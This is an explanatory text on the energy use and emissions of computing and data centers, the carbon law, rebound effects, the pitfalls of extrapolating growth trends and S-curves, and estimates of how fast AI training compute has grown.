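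In *Moore's Law and ICT Innovation in the Anthropocene*, Bol, Pirson and Dekimpe (2021) applied this kind of breakdown to three parts of the computing industry. Total energy use grew in all three. Dividing the growth in energy use by the growth in output gives the change in energy per unit of output.

| Activity | Growth in output per year | Energy per unit of output, per year | Total energy, per year |
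|---|---|---|---|
| Chip making, 2004–2019 | Transistors: about +47% | −18% to −24% | +12% to +20% |
| Mobile internet, 2010–2015 | Data: +73% | −36% | +10% |
| Data centers, 2010–2018 | Virtual machines: +26% | −16% to −20% | +0.7% to +6.5% |

In chip making, the area of silicon that factories processed grew about 4% a year. The electricity needed per wafer grew 7% to 15% a year, because finer transistors take more manufacturing steps. Moore's law still cut the energy needed to make each transistor, but not fast enough to offset the growth in the number of transistors, so total energy use rose. The estimate for total energy is probably too high, because the figures for electricity per wafer come from a series of advanced logic processes, and factories also kept making many chips with older, simpler ones.

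Over five years, the amount of data carried by mobile networks grew to about 15 times its starting level, while the networks' energy use rose by about 60%. Operators handled the extra data partly by sending more of it over the same radio frequencies, but they also built more base stations.

Bol and colleagues compare these trends with the 7.6% yearly cut in global emissions needed to keep warming close to 1.5 °C. Only data centers appeared to be reducing their emissions, by buying clean electricity, while their energy use rose slightly. Bol and colleagues doubt that this helped much globally, because the purchases may have left other customers with more fossil power.

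Researchers have suggested several reasons why energy use kept rising. Chipmakers must recover growing development costs, mainly by selling more chips. Engineers also pursue higher specifications, such as more pixels or processor cores, without asking whether anyone needs them. The broadest suggestion is that economic growth can't be separated from energy use for long on a global scale. These are hypotheses, and three data series of five to fifteen years are not enough to test them.

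### Why data center energy use stayed nearly flat

The low estimate for data centers comes from a 2020 study in *Science* by Eric Masanet and four colleagues. One of them, Koomey, gives the main results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). The world's data centers used 194 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%. Over the same period, the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level.

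The result surprised people because several well-known estimates had suggested that energy use might have doubled. Masanet and Lei (2020) write in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that those estimates scaled up an old total using internet traffic or investment, which left out most efficiency gains. The *Science* study was instead based on the equipment in use and how much energy each type needed.

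Much of the gain came from virtualization software, which lets several applications share one server, so 6.5 times as many instances needed only 30% more servers. Companies were also moving their computing from small server rooms to large cloud data centers with efficient cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total energy use to that of its computing equipment, fell by 25% on average. Since 1.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.98, total energy use would have stayed roughly flat as long as the average server drew no more power than before. Better chips allowed each server to do more work with that power.

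Much of this improvement can happen only once, because a new AI data center that already has efficient cooling can't repeat the gain from moving out of an old server room. Bashir, Irwin and colleagues point out in *Sustainable Computing* (2022) that Google's PUE is already about 1.1, while the industry average is 1.57. Moving a task from an average data center to one of Google's cuts its energy use by 30%, but even perfect cooling would save Google only another 9%.

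Demand was also growing more slowly than demand for AI computing does now. It rose 6.5-fold in eight years, or 26% a year. Masanet's team calculated that further efficiency gains could offset one more doubling of demand after 2018, and at that rate the doubling would take three years. Masanet and Lei warned at the time that AI might push demand beyond what efficiency could offset.

It is uncertain how flat the period was. Another estimate based on equipment counts gave growth of 6.5% a year, or about 65% over the eight years, mainly because it assumed different values for server power, cooling and the share of large data centers. The output measure is also imprecise, because virtual machines vary in how much computation they do.

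Whether data center emissions rose or fell depends on which estimate of energy growth is used. Bashir and colleagues combine energy growth of 0.65% a year with the improvement in the US power grid, where the electricity generated per gram of CO2 rose about 2.3% a year, which gives a fall in emissions of 1.6% a year. With energy growth of 6.5%, the same calculation gives a rise of about 4% a year. Both results are rough because they apply US grid figures to data centers worldwide.

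### Electricity and emissions since 2018

Data center electricity use is no longer flat. In April 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before. If that figure is comparable with the 205 TWh for 2018, use has grown about 13% a year since then.

The IEA's newest outlook, from November 2026, projects that data centers will use about 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, roughly double the current level. It expects their emissions to rise by 70% (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). If electricity use doubles while emissions rise by 70%, carbon per kilowatt-hour falls by about 15%. The decline is modest because the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large data centers in the United States, and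 coal to supply nearly half for AI data centers in China. In the European Union, renewable sources would supply about 70%.

In its April report, the IEA projected that data center emissions would double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of all emissions from electricity. That implies roughly 175 million tonnes today. IEA slides from 2025 give 500 million tonnes as a possible level for 2035. Masanet and Lei refuted a popular claim that data centers emit as much as aviation, about 900 million tonnes. Data centers used 205 TWh of electricity, so each kilowatt-hour would have had to release 4.4 kilograms of CO2, more than four times as much as coal power does. The claim is still wrong for data centers, but it holds for digital technology as a whole, since Bol and colleagues put the total for devices, networks and data centers at about 1,400 million tonnes of CO2e.

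Google and Microsoft's combined location-based emissions for 2023 were about 10% of the IEA's implied current figure, and their market-based emissions were only about 2%.

Scientific computing shows a similar rise. *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC* (Rao and Chien, 2025) estimates emissions for the Top 500, a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Few owners publish their power use, so Rao and Chien modeled each machine from its processors, memory and location or, where data was too sparse, used the average of ten neighbors in the ranking. They estimate 1.39 million tonnes of operational emissions a year and 1.88 million tonnes of embodied emissions. The embodied emissions occur once. Spread over six years, they would be about 18% of the annual total.

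A new list appears twice a year. Over two years, each new list replaced 48 machines on average, raising operational emissions by 5% and embodied emissions by 1%, or 10.3% and 2% a year. If these rates continue, operational emissions in 2030 will be 1.8 times those of 2024. Two years is a short basis for such a projection. The list always has 500 places, so it can show machines getting larger but not more numerous. The embodied figures are even less certain, because the model tends to underestimate emissions from unusual accelerators and storage has a large effect on the result.

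### A worked example for AI chips

The identity gives a rough idea of how fast emissions from AI chips could grow. Suppose the compute stock grows 2.6× a year, somewhat less than the tripling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. Carbon per computation improved about 1.3× a year from Google's TPU v4i to v6e, and about 1.9× a year from v5p to Ironwood. If chips keep the same utilization, emissions grow by a factor of

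2.6 / 1.3 = 2.0 a year at the slower rate of improvement

2.6 / 1.9 = 1.37 a year at the faster rate

After five years, emissions would be 32 times as high in the slower case and almost 5 times as high in the faster one. Carbon per computation would have to fall by a factor of 2.6 every year, halving about every nine months, to keep emissions constant.

Both rates of improvement describe new chips, while older ones keep running. Suppose all chips in service start with the same carbon per computation, and the company adds 1.6 units of new capacity for every unit it has. If the new chips are 1.9 times as clean, emissions in the first year grow by a factor of

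1 + 1.6 / 1.9 = 1.84

rather than 1.37. If both growth rates hold for many years, the growth of emissions approaches 1.37× a year, but from a higher starting level.

The compute stock also measures rated capacity rather than actual use. Both rates of improvement come from one company and include credit for its clean-power purchases. The faster rate is based on a single new generation of chips.

The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If carbon per kilowatt-hour stayed about the same, their emissions also grew about 1.5×, which is within the range of the example. The IEA expects growth in their electricity use to slow to about 1.25× a year, enough to triple it by 2030, because shortages of grid connections and equipment slow construction.

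Total data center emissions grow more slowly because much of the load is not AI. If electricity use grew 50% at AI-focused sites and 17% overall, those sites used at most about a third of data center electricity in 2024, unless use at the other sites fell.

### The carbon law

Moore's law doesn't limit how many transistors the industry makes. Some researchers want computing to follow a rule for total emissions instead. Rockström, Gaffney and Rogelj (2017), in *A roadmap for rapid decarbonization*, proposed a "carbon law" under which the world halves its carbon dioxide emissions every decade, a cut of 6.7% a year. Future Earth's *A carbon law offers pathway to halve emissions every decade say researchers* (2017) lists milestones of 40 billion tonnes in 2020, 20 in 2030, 10 in 2040 and 5 in 2050. Removing carbon from the air would offset the remaining emissions.

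The proposal was modeled on Moore's law. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Curbing emissions with a new "carbon law"* (2017), the same rule can apply to countries, cities and industries. A fixed rate gives each a target for the current decade, so they can't leave most of the work until shortly before 2050. Delay makes the early milestones much harder to meet. If emissions were still 40 billion tonnes at the end of 2026, reaching 20 billion four years later would require cutting them by 16% a year.

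Pargman and colleagues (2020), in *From Moore's Law to the Carbon Law*, brought the idea into computer science. They belong to a research community called Computing within Limits, which designs systems for a future with scarcer resources. Its members had only vague and differing ideas of that future, and Pargman and colleagues suggested the carbon law as a common starting point. Their example is flying at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm that wants its travel emissions to follow the carbon law. The team built tools that show staff how much they fly. The proposal is about what computing should be designed for. It does not replace Moore's law with new targets for chips.

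To follow the carbon law, data centers would have to cut their emissions 29% in five years, but the IEA expects those emissions to rise 70% by 2030. If their electricity use doubles over that time, carbon per kilowatt-hour would have to fall by about 65%, rather than the 15% implied by the IEA's forecast.

A common objection is that decarbonization does not work like chipmaking. In *Seeing Carbon Through Silicon*, Pasek (2019) argues that shrinking transistors made chips better in every way at once, but power grids and solar panels don't improve by shrinking. Pasek also objects to the comparison's politics, because it suggests that executives and engineers can deliver the change while everyone else goes along. Pasek argues that even Moore's law depended on heavy military spending as well as coordination within the industry.

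The comparison between the carbon law and Moore's law partly holds. Bashir and colleagues note that the price of solar modules has fallen about 20% with every doubling of production, or roughly 10% a year over fifty years. But while a chipmaker can succeed by selling better chips even if the old ones stay in use, new solar farms reduce emissions only if fossil-fuel plants run less. The carbon law is a useful target, but Moore's law offers little evidence that the world will meet it.

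### Rebound effects

When efficiency lowers the cost of a service, people may use more of it and cancel part of the saving. Economists call this a rebound effect. If use grows so much that total energy consumption rises, they call it the Jevons paradox, or backfire. Bashir and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in price.

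Savings on electricity alone would not raise demand for AI computing enough to increase total energy use, because electricity is too small a part of the cost. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs only about a tenth as much as the chip itself, so halving the energy per computation would lower the total cost by about 4.5%. Energy use would fall unless that price cut doubled demand. Cheaper hardware lowers the price much more, and it can raise demand whether or not the chips become more efficient.

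Rebound is stronger where electricity is scarce. A company with a 1,000-megawatt grid connection and more customers than it can serve will use all of that power whichever chips it runs. Doubling the chips' efficiency then doubles the computation and saves no energy at that site. Pargman (2022) gives a similar example from outside computing in *Computing within Limits and Carbon Law computing*. The number of large vending machines on Japanese streets, which is limited by space as well as cost, has not changed since 1995.

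Demand for AI has certainly grown faster than efficiency. The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Large AI providers reported three times as many active users over the past year, and electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 1.5×. These figures would fit together if each user's demand, measured in tasks of the same kind, had grown fivefold:

3 × 5 × 1/10 = 1.5

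This is a rough reconstruction, since the data centers also train models. But higher demand per user is plausible, because generating video or running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. By contrast, replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data center electricity.

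Not all of this growth is rebound, because models also became more capable and people would have wanted to use them more even if energy per task had stayed the same. Measuring the rebound would require knowing how much AI people would have used without the efficiency gains.

### Limiting demand

Some researchers conclude that efficiency will never be enough. Bol and colleagues call for "sobriety", meaning restraint in how much computing people use and what engineers develop. Eeckhout, in *The Sustainability Gap for Computing*, calculates that the footprint of each device would have to fall 15.5% a year to meet the Paris climate agreement if the population and the demand for devices keep growing as they have. If the footprint per device did not change, computing's emissions would be 5.4 times too high within a decade. *The belief in Moore's Law is undermining ICT climate action* (2024) adds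 that faith in constant innovation gives businesses and politicians a reason to put off stronger measures.

In *Frugal Computing*, Vanderbauwhede (2023) proposes treating computing as a scarce resource and keeping devices much longer. He projects that computing could emit 10 billion tonnes of CO2e in 2040, almost 80% of what the world could emit that year while limiting warming to 1.5 °C. This projection is unreliable because it draws on older extrapolations, including some that Masanet and Lei criticized, and because its starting figure for data centers, 700 TWh around 2020, is far higher than the IEA's estimate for 2025.

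Vanderbauwhede's advice to keep devices longer makes sense for phones, since most of their emissions come from manufacturing, but it can be wrong for AI chips. Even counting its manufacture, a new TPU v6e causes less than half the emissions per FLOP of a v4i already in service, so replacing the old chip lowers emissions if computation stays the same. A limit on total computation would avoid the problem of growing demand, but someone would have to decide which uses to give up.

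The main argument against such limits is that computing can reduce emissions elsewhere. The IEA says AI could cut energy-sector emissions by far more than data centers emit, if companies overcame the barriers to using it. In its 2026 report, the agency estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy in 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That equals about 3,600 TWh, more than three times the electricity it expects data centers to use in 2030.

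The same report estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise global energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel the entire saving. Rebound effects could also reduce the saving, for example if people switched from public transport to self-driving cars. The savings come from particular uses, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, so limits on video generation or other energy-intensive entertainment would not reduce them.

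## When a past growth trend can be used as a forecast

Forecasts for 2030 and beyond, whether of data center electricity use or AI ability, often assume that a past growth rate will continue. Such trend extrapolation works only if the method of measurement stayed the same, the quantity grew at a stable rate, the causes of the growth persist, and the quantity does not reach a limit before the forecast date.

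### How the assumptions fail

The meaning of a series can change while its name stays the same. In 1975, Moore switched from the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component to the largest number per chip. Measures of AI ability are newer and less settled. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) proposes different values from the same test results by changing the statistical model. Confusing related quantities also causes errors. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) warns against treating cumulative stocks, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable.

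A good fit over a long period can hide a recent change in the growth rate. In 2011, a single trend line fit 63 years of data on computer energy efficiency, although progress had been slower since about 2000.

Knowing the cause of a trend helps a forecaster notice when it is about to end. Dennard scaling improved efficiency only while voltages could fall, so rising leakage current, which limited further voltage cuts, was an early warning. Moore's law also depended on a research workforce that grew more than 18-fold, so extrapolating transistor density meant assuming that research budgets would keep growing.

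Limits are the hardest of the four to check, because early growth looks much the same whether the limit is near or far.

### Why the early part of an S-curve looks exponential

Many quantities follow an S-curve, growing faster and faster until a turning point and then leveling off toward a ceiling. The best-known S-curve is the logistic curve:

growth per year = k × y × (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. While y is tiny compared with L, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is exponential. The percentage growth rate has fallen by only a tenth when y reaches 10% of the ceiling, and by half when y reaches the turning point at half the ceiling.

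Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five years they differ by 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. Ten years later the largest is 34 times the smallest.

Three error-free measurements would be enough to calculate the ceiling of a truly logistic process. But real processes need not be logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half the ceiling, so even unlimited, error-free early data contain no information about where the ceiling is. Marketing researchers met the same problem with new products. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) concludes, citing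 work from the 1980s, that early sales do not determine the rest of the curve.

An S-curve fitted to data from before the turning point tends to place that point too early and the ceiling too low. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real turning point arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling tend toward twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly.

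Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, found that 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, followed S-curves of very similar shape. Their forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level. However, all 120 technologies are mature, so the test leaves out those that are still growing, for which the uncertainty is much larger. The paper's 90% interval for world solar generation in 2050 runs from 18,000 to 290,000 TWh, a 16-fold range. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies*, question whether wind and solar power follow a simple S-curve at all.

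### Progress with time or with production

Moore's law, applied to technologies in general, means that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. In symbols:

Moore's law: cost = a × e^(−rt)

Wright's law: cost = b × x^(−w)

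where t is time, x is cumulative production, and a, b, r and w are constants for each technology. A common explanation of Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by making things.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They fitted each formula only to data from before a chosen past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened next, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law forecast best and Moore's law came close behind. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of formula. A formula combining Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

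The two laws performed alike because production of most of the technologies grew roughly exponentially. If cost falls as e^(-rt), as Moore's law predicts, and cumulative production grows as e^(pt), then cost also follows Wright's law with exponent w = r/p. Suppose a product's cost falls 10% a year and its cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls 19% with each doubling, and both laws give the same forecast. The forecasts differ once production growth changes. If cumulative production starts doubling every four years instead, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall only about 5% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10%.

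The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters for a product whose sales can't keep growing at their present rate, but Nagy and colleagues had data on too few such products to tell which law would be right. A close fit to Wright's law also doesn't prove that production lowers costs, since lower costs increase sales.

### How forecast errors grow

A useful forecast also needs an estimate of its likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating progress as a random walk with drift:

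y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after an unusually good year, cost continues from its new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

To forecast τ years ahead, one adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest value. If the estimate uses m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is

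K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true drift. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so if the forecast period is longer than the record, the misjudged drift contributes more to the expected squared error than future shocks do. The formula assumes that K is known. Estimating K from the same record multiplies the result by (m−1)/(m−3), which matters most for short records.

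Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Each of these hindcasts used only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years come in runs. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. Using up to 16 yearly changes instead of four also reduced the errors about as much as expected, which suggests that most of the technologies had fairly stable growth rates.

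These results probably make extrapolation look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and excluded 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their full records. One was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose about 14% a year in their data. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to exclude. On the other hand, some products changed in quality as well as price. Television sets, for example, improved greatly. Farmer and Lafond expect more consistent units would make forecasts more accurate.

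### What two years of data can show

Farmer and Lafond's figures for transistors show how much the length of a record matters. Cost per transistor had a K of 0.24 and a drift of −0.50, which means transistors per dollar grew by a factor of e^0.50, or 1.65, each year. The table applies the formula to three records with this growth rate. Each range should contain the actual growth 95% of the time.

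| Length of record | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.9× to 2.9× | 1.7× to 87× | 4× to 5,700× |
| 10 years | 1.0× to 2.7× | 3.4× to 44× | 18× to 1,200× |
| 37 years | 1.0× to 2.7× | 4.0× to 37× | 28× to 790× |

Two years of data are almost as good as 37 for forecasting next year's growth. Five years ahead, the central forecast is 12-fold growth, but the range based on the two years of data runs from less than 2-fold to more than 64-fold.

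Even this is optimistic, because the example takes K from the long record. Two yearly changes are far too few to estimate K, and with three or fewer the formula gives no finite expected error unless K is known from elsewhere. Transistors were also unusually predictable for a technology that improved so fast. Memory chips improved at a similar rate, but their K was 0.38. Using that K and the memory chips' own drift, two years of data give a five-year range of 0.4× to about 210×.

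In a random walk with drift, the estimated growth rate depends only on the first and last values, so monthly data over two years give the same estimate as yearly data over the same period. More frequent measurements improve the estimate of the volatility, K, but estimating the growth rate more precisely requires a longer record.

### Three forecasts of computing's energy use

In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used 290 billion kWh a year, or 8% of US electricity, and that computing as a whole used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that computing would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade, as quoted in American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo*. Mills had prepared the underlying report for the Greening Earth Society, which was funded by an association of coal interests, according to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark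 Mills and Amory Lovins*.

*Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999) checked the starting figure item by item and found it was about eight times too high.

| Equipment | Mills, TWh a year | Corrected, TWh a year | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large web companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kilowatts per machine with cooling, not 250 |
| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Several websites share one server, which also uses less power |
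| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Electricity use per minute of calls, from a phone company |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 watts per typical PC, not 1,000 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 | 200 watts per typical PC, and fewer hours online |

In a later study, Koomey's group estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, including the electricity used to manufacture it (Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*). National statistics were also a reason for caution, because growth in US electricity sales had slowed since 1995, from 2.6% a year to 2.1%, just as internet use began to grow rapidly.

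Consistent measurement was therefore the main assumption that failed. To go from 13% to 50% in ten years, the share would have to grow 14% a year. At that rate, a share starting at 3% would reach only about 12%. The growth rate also had little support, because the last comprehensive survey of office equipment, from 1995, left out network hardware. By 2010, data centers used about 2% of US electricity, according to slides from NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials. That figure excludes PCs and telephone networks, but they could not plausibly have made up the difference.

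In 2015, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) projected that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces. The University of Glasgow's *Low carbon and sustainable computing* notes that the figure covers only computing devices, without networks or data center infrastructure. The projection wrongly assumes that growth has no limit, since computing can't use more energy than exists. The SIA has since acknowledged that market forces would slow the growth of computing first. Its calculation is still a valid warning that either computing must grow more slowly or its efficiency must improve faster, but it doesn't show which will happen.

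The world is also far from that limit. IEA figures imply that global energy consumption will be roughly 120,000 TWh in 2035. For data centers alone to use that much by 2040, their electricity use would have to grow 44% a year from its 2025 level of 485 TWh. Their use grew 17% in 2025, and at that rate it would reach about 5,100 TWh in 2040.

In the same year, Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler published projections in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*. In their worst case, communication technology would use 30,000 TWh in 2030, more than the world's electricity consumption when the Glasgow page appeared. According to that page, all computing and communication technology used about 3,000 TWh around 2020, so use would have to grow tenfold in ten years. The IEA expects data centers to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, which would leave 29,000 TWh for devices and networks, almost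 13 times as much as they used in 2020.

The worst case is therefore almost certainly wrong. It would have required energy use to follow demand much more closely than it has, for example in mobile networks. Andrae and Edler presented it as a worst case, so its failure counts against them less than a failed central forecast would.

Extrapolating from the years of slow growth would have been wrong too. Data center electricity use rose only 6% from 2010 to 2018, and continuing that trend gives about 215 TWh for 2025, less than half the IEA's estimate. The causes of the slow growth did not persist, since many of the efficiency gains could happen only once.

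### Forecasts that growth would stop

Predictions of an imminent peak in world oil production have failed for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected the peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues collected many later predictions and found that production kept rising as the predicted dates passed. These forecasters had plenty of data and were right that oil is finite, but they wrongly thought they could tell from past production when the limit would take effect. A study from July 2020 made a similar mistake about COVID-19, predicting a total of 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases.

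A more recent example is the time horizon of leading AI models, which METR reported in 2025 had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and found that the turning point had already passed, in June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its turning point, so the fit left room for only one more doubling. It matched the data much better than METR's exponential curve, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. However, METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives the longest horizons less weight, so the comparison favors the logistic curve.

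According to the essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model departed from the predicted plateau. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a time horizon of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The newer figure comes from a different, harder set of tasks, but that can hardly explain such a large increase.

Ge and colleagues presented their curve to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast. Their argument about causes still holds even though the fit failed. In their model, a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason step by step. As one levels off, the other can keep overall growth looking exponential, but growth then continues only if developers keep finding new sources of improvement.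 *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* takes the opposite side of the debate but reaches a compatible conclusion, that the best way to predict how long an exponential will last is to understand the process that produces it.

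## How fast AI computing power has grown, and why

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. In the first well-known measurement, from 2018, growth was more than twice as fast. The two figures differ mainly because they cover different models and years. The supply of AI chips has grown more slowly, and estimates of its growth rate have also changed.

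### Estimating training compute

Companies rarely publish how many FLOP a training run took, so outsiders calculate the number in one of two ways. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, from 2018, demonstrates both on AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 drew attention to deep learning. If a paper describes the network in enough detail, one can count the operations:

FLOP = multiply-and-adds per example × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the data

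The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-and-add is two operations. The factor of 3 is there because training runs the network forward on an example and then backward to adjust its parameters, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-and-adds per image in the forward pass and went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which comes to 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP.

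The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that peak achieved and the training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. If the cards achieved a third of that peak, the total is 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. The two methods agree less well for a 2016 system that searched for good network designs, where the hardware method gives a result 40% higher than counting does. OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

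The hardware method also works for models whose design is secret, but it requires the number of chips and the training time. The developers of Megatron-Turing NLG, a large language model from 2021, described their machines but did not give the training time, so Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, used the developers' estimate for a planned model about twice as large. When a company reveals even less, estimators have to infer the missing numbers from its known data centers or from similar models.

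In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) expect most of their estimates of training compute to be right within a factor of about two. Such errors matter less for the growth rate than for any single model. If the last estimate in a ten-year series is double the true figure, the annual growth factor from the first model to the last is only about 7% too high. Secrecy distorts the growth rate more when it keeps the largest models out of the data. The estimates cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it.

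### How the measured trend changed

OpenAI found that the computation used to train the most demanding AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold in about five years, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. At the 18-month doubling that OpenAI used for Moore's law, it would have grown only 12-fold, according to OpenAI's original text, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI wrote that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term, but that past trends could not show how long it would last.

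The OpenAI trend was based on 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 and found a doubling time of about six months from 2010 to 2022, compared with 21 months before 2010, which was close to the rate of Moore's law. For the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, their data gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's estimate for that period.

Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations. Growth may have slowed after 2017. Alternatively, a few companies may have started a separate trend in late 2015, when they began training models with 10 to 100 times as much computation as other models then. In that case, OpenAI's line was too steep because it ran from early ordinary models to later exceptional ones. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, but not confidently. They had first picked out the exceptional models by eye and then chosen a statistical threshold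 to match.

| Study | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Notable models, without the largest | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | The largest models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Models among the ten largest at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
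| Epoch AI, 2026 | Leading language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

By 2024, Epoch AI had tripled the number of estimates and found that growth among the largest models had slowed around 2018. One possible reason is that early experiments were tiny compared with what available computers could handle, so developers could scale up quickly. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Growth since the slowdown has been 4.2× a year, excluding AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which used most of their computation to simulate games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3×.

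Language models grew even faster at first, by 9.5× a year from 2017 to 2024, because the early ones were small. Once they became the largest models in the field, around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, their growth slowed to about 5× a year.

Epoch AI checked its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. At 4× to 5× a year, GPT-4 would have taken between 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 2 × 10^25. The check is partly circular because GPT-4 was among the models used to calculate the rates. Data from before GPT-3 gave rates between 3.2× and 6.9× a year, depending on which models were included. Extrapolating those rates to March 2023 gives about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a much wider range that still includes the estimate for GPT-4.

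### Extending the 2018 trend

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Lohn and Musser, OpenAI's trend line predicted 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release in May 2020. Grok 4 came 61 months later, which is 18 doublings of 3.4 months:

1.7 × 10^24 × 2^18 = 4.5 × 10^29 FLOP

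That is about 900 times the estimate for Grok 4. Continuing from AlphaGo Zero itself, which was far above the fitted line, gives a figure nearly 50,000 times too high.

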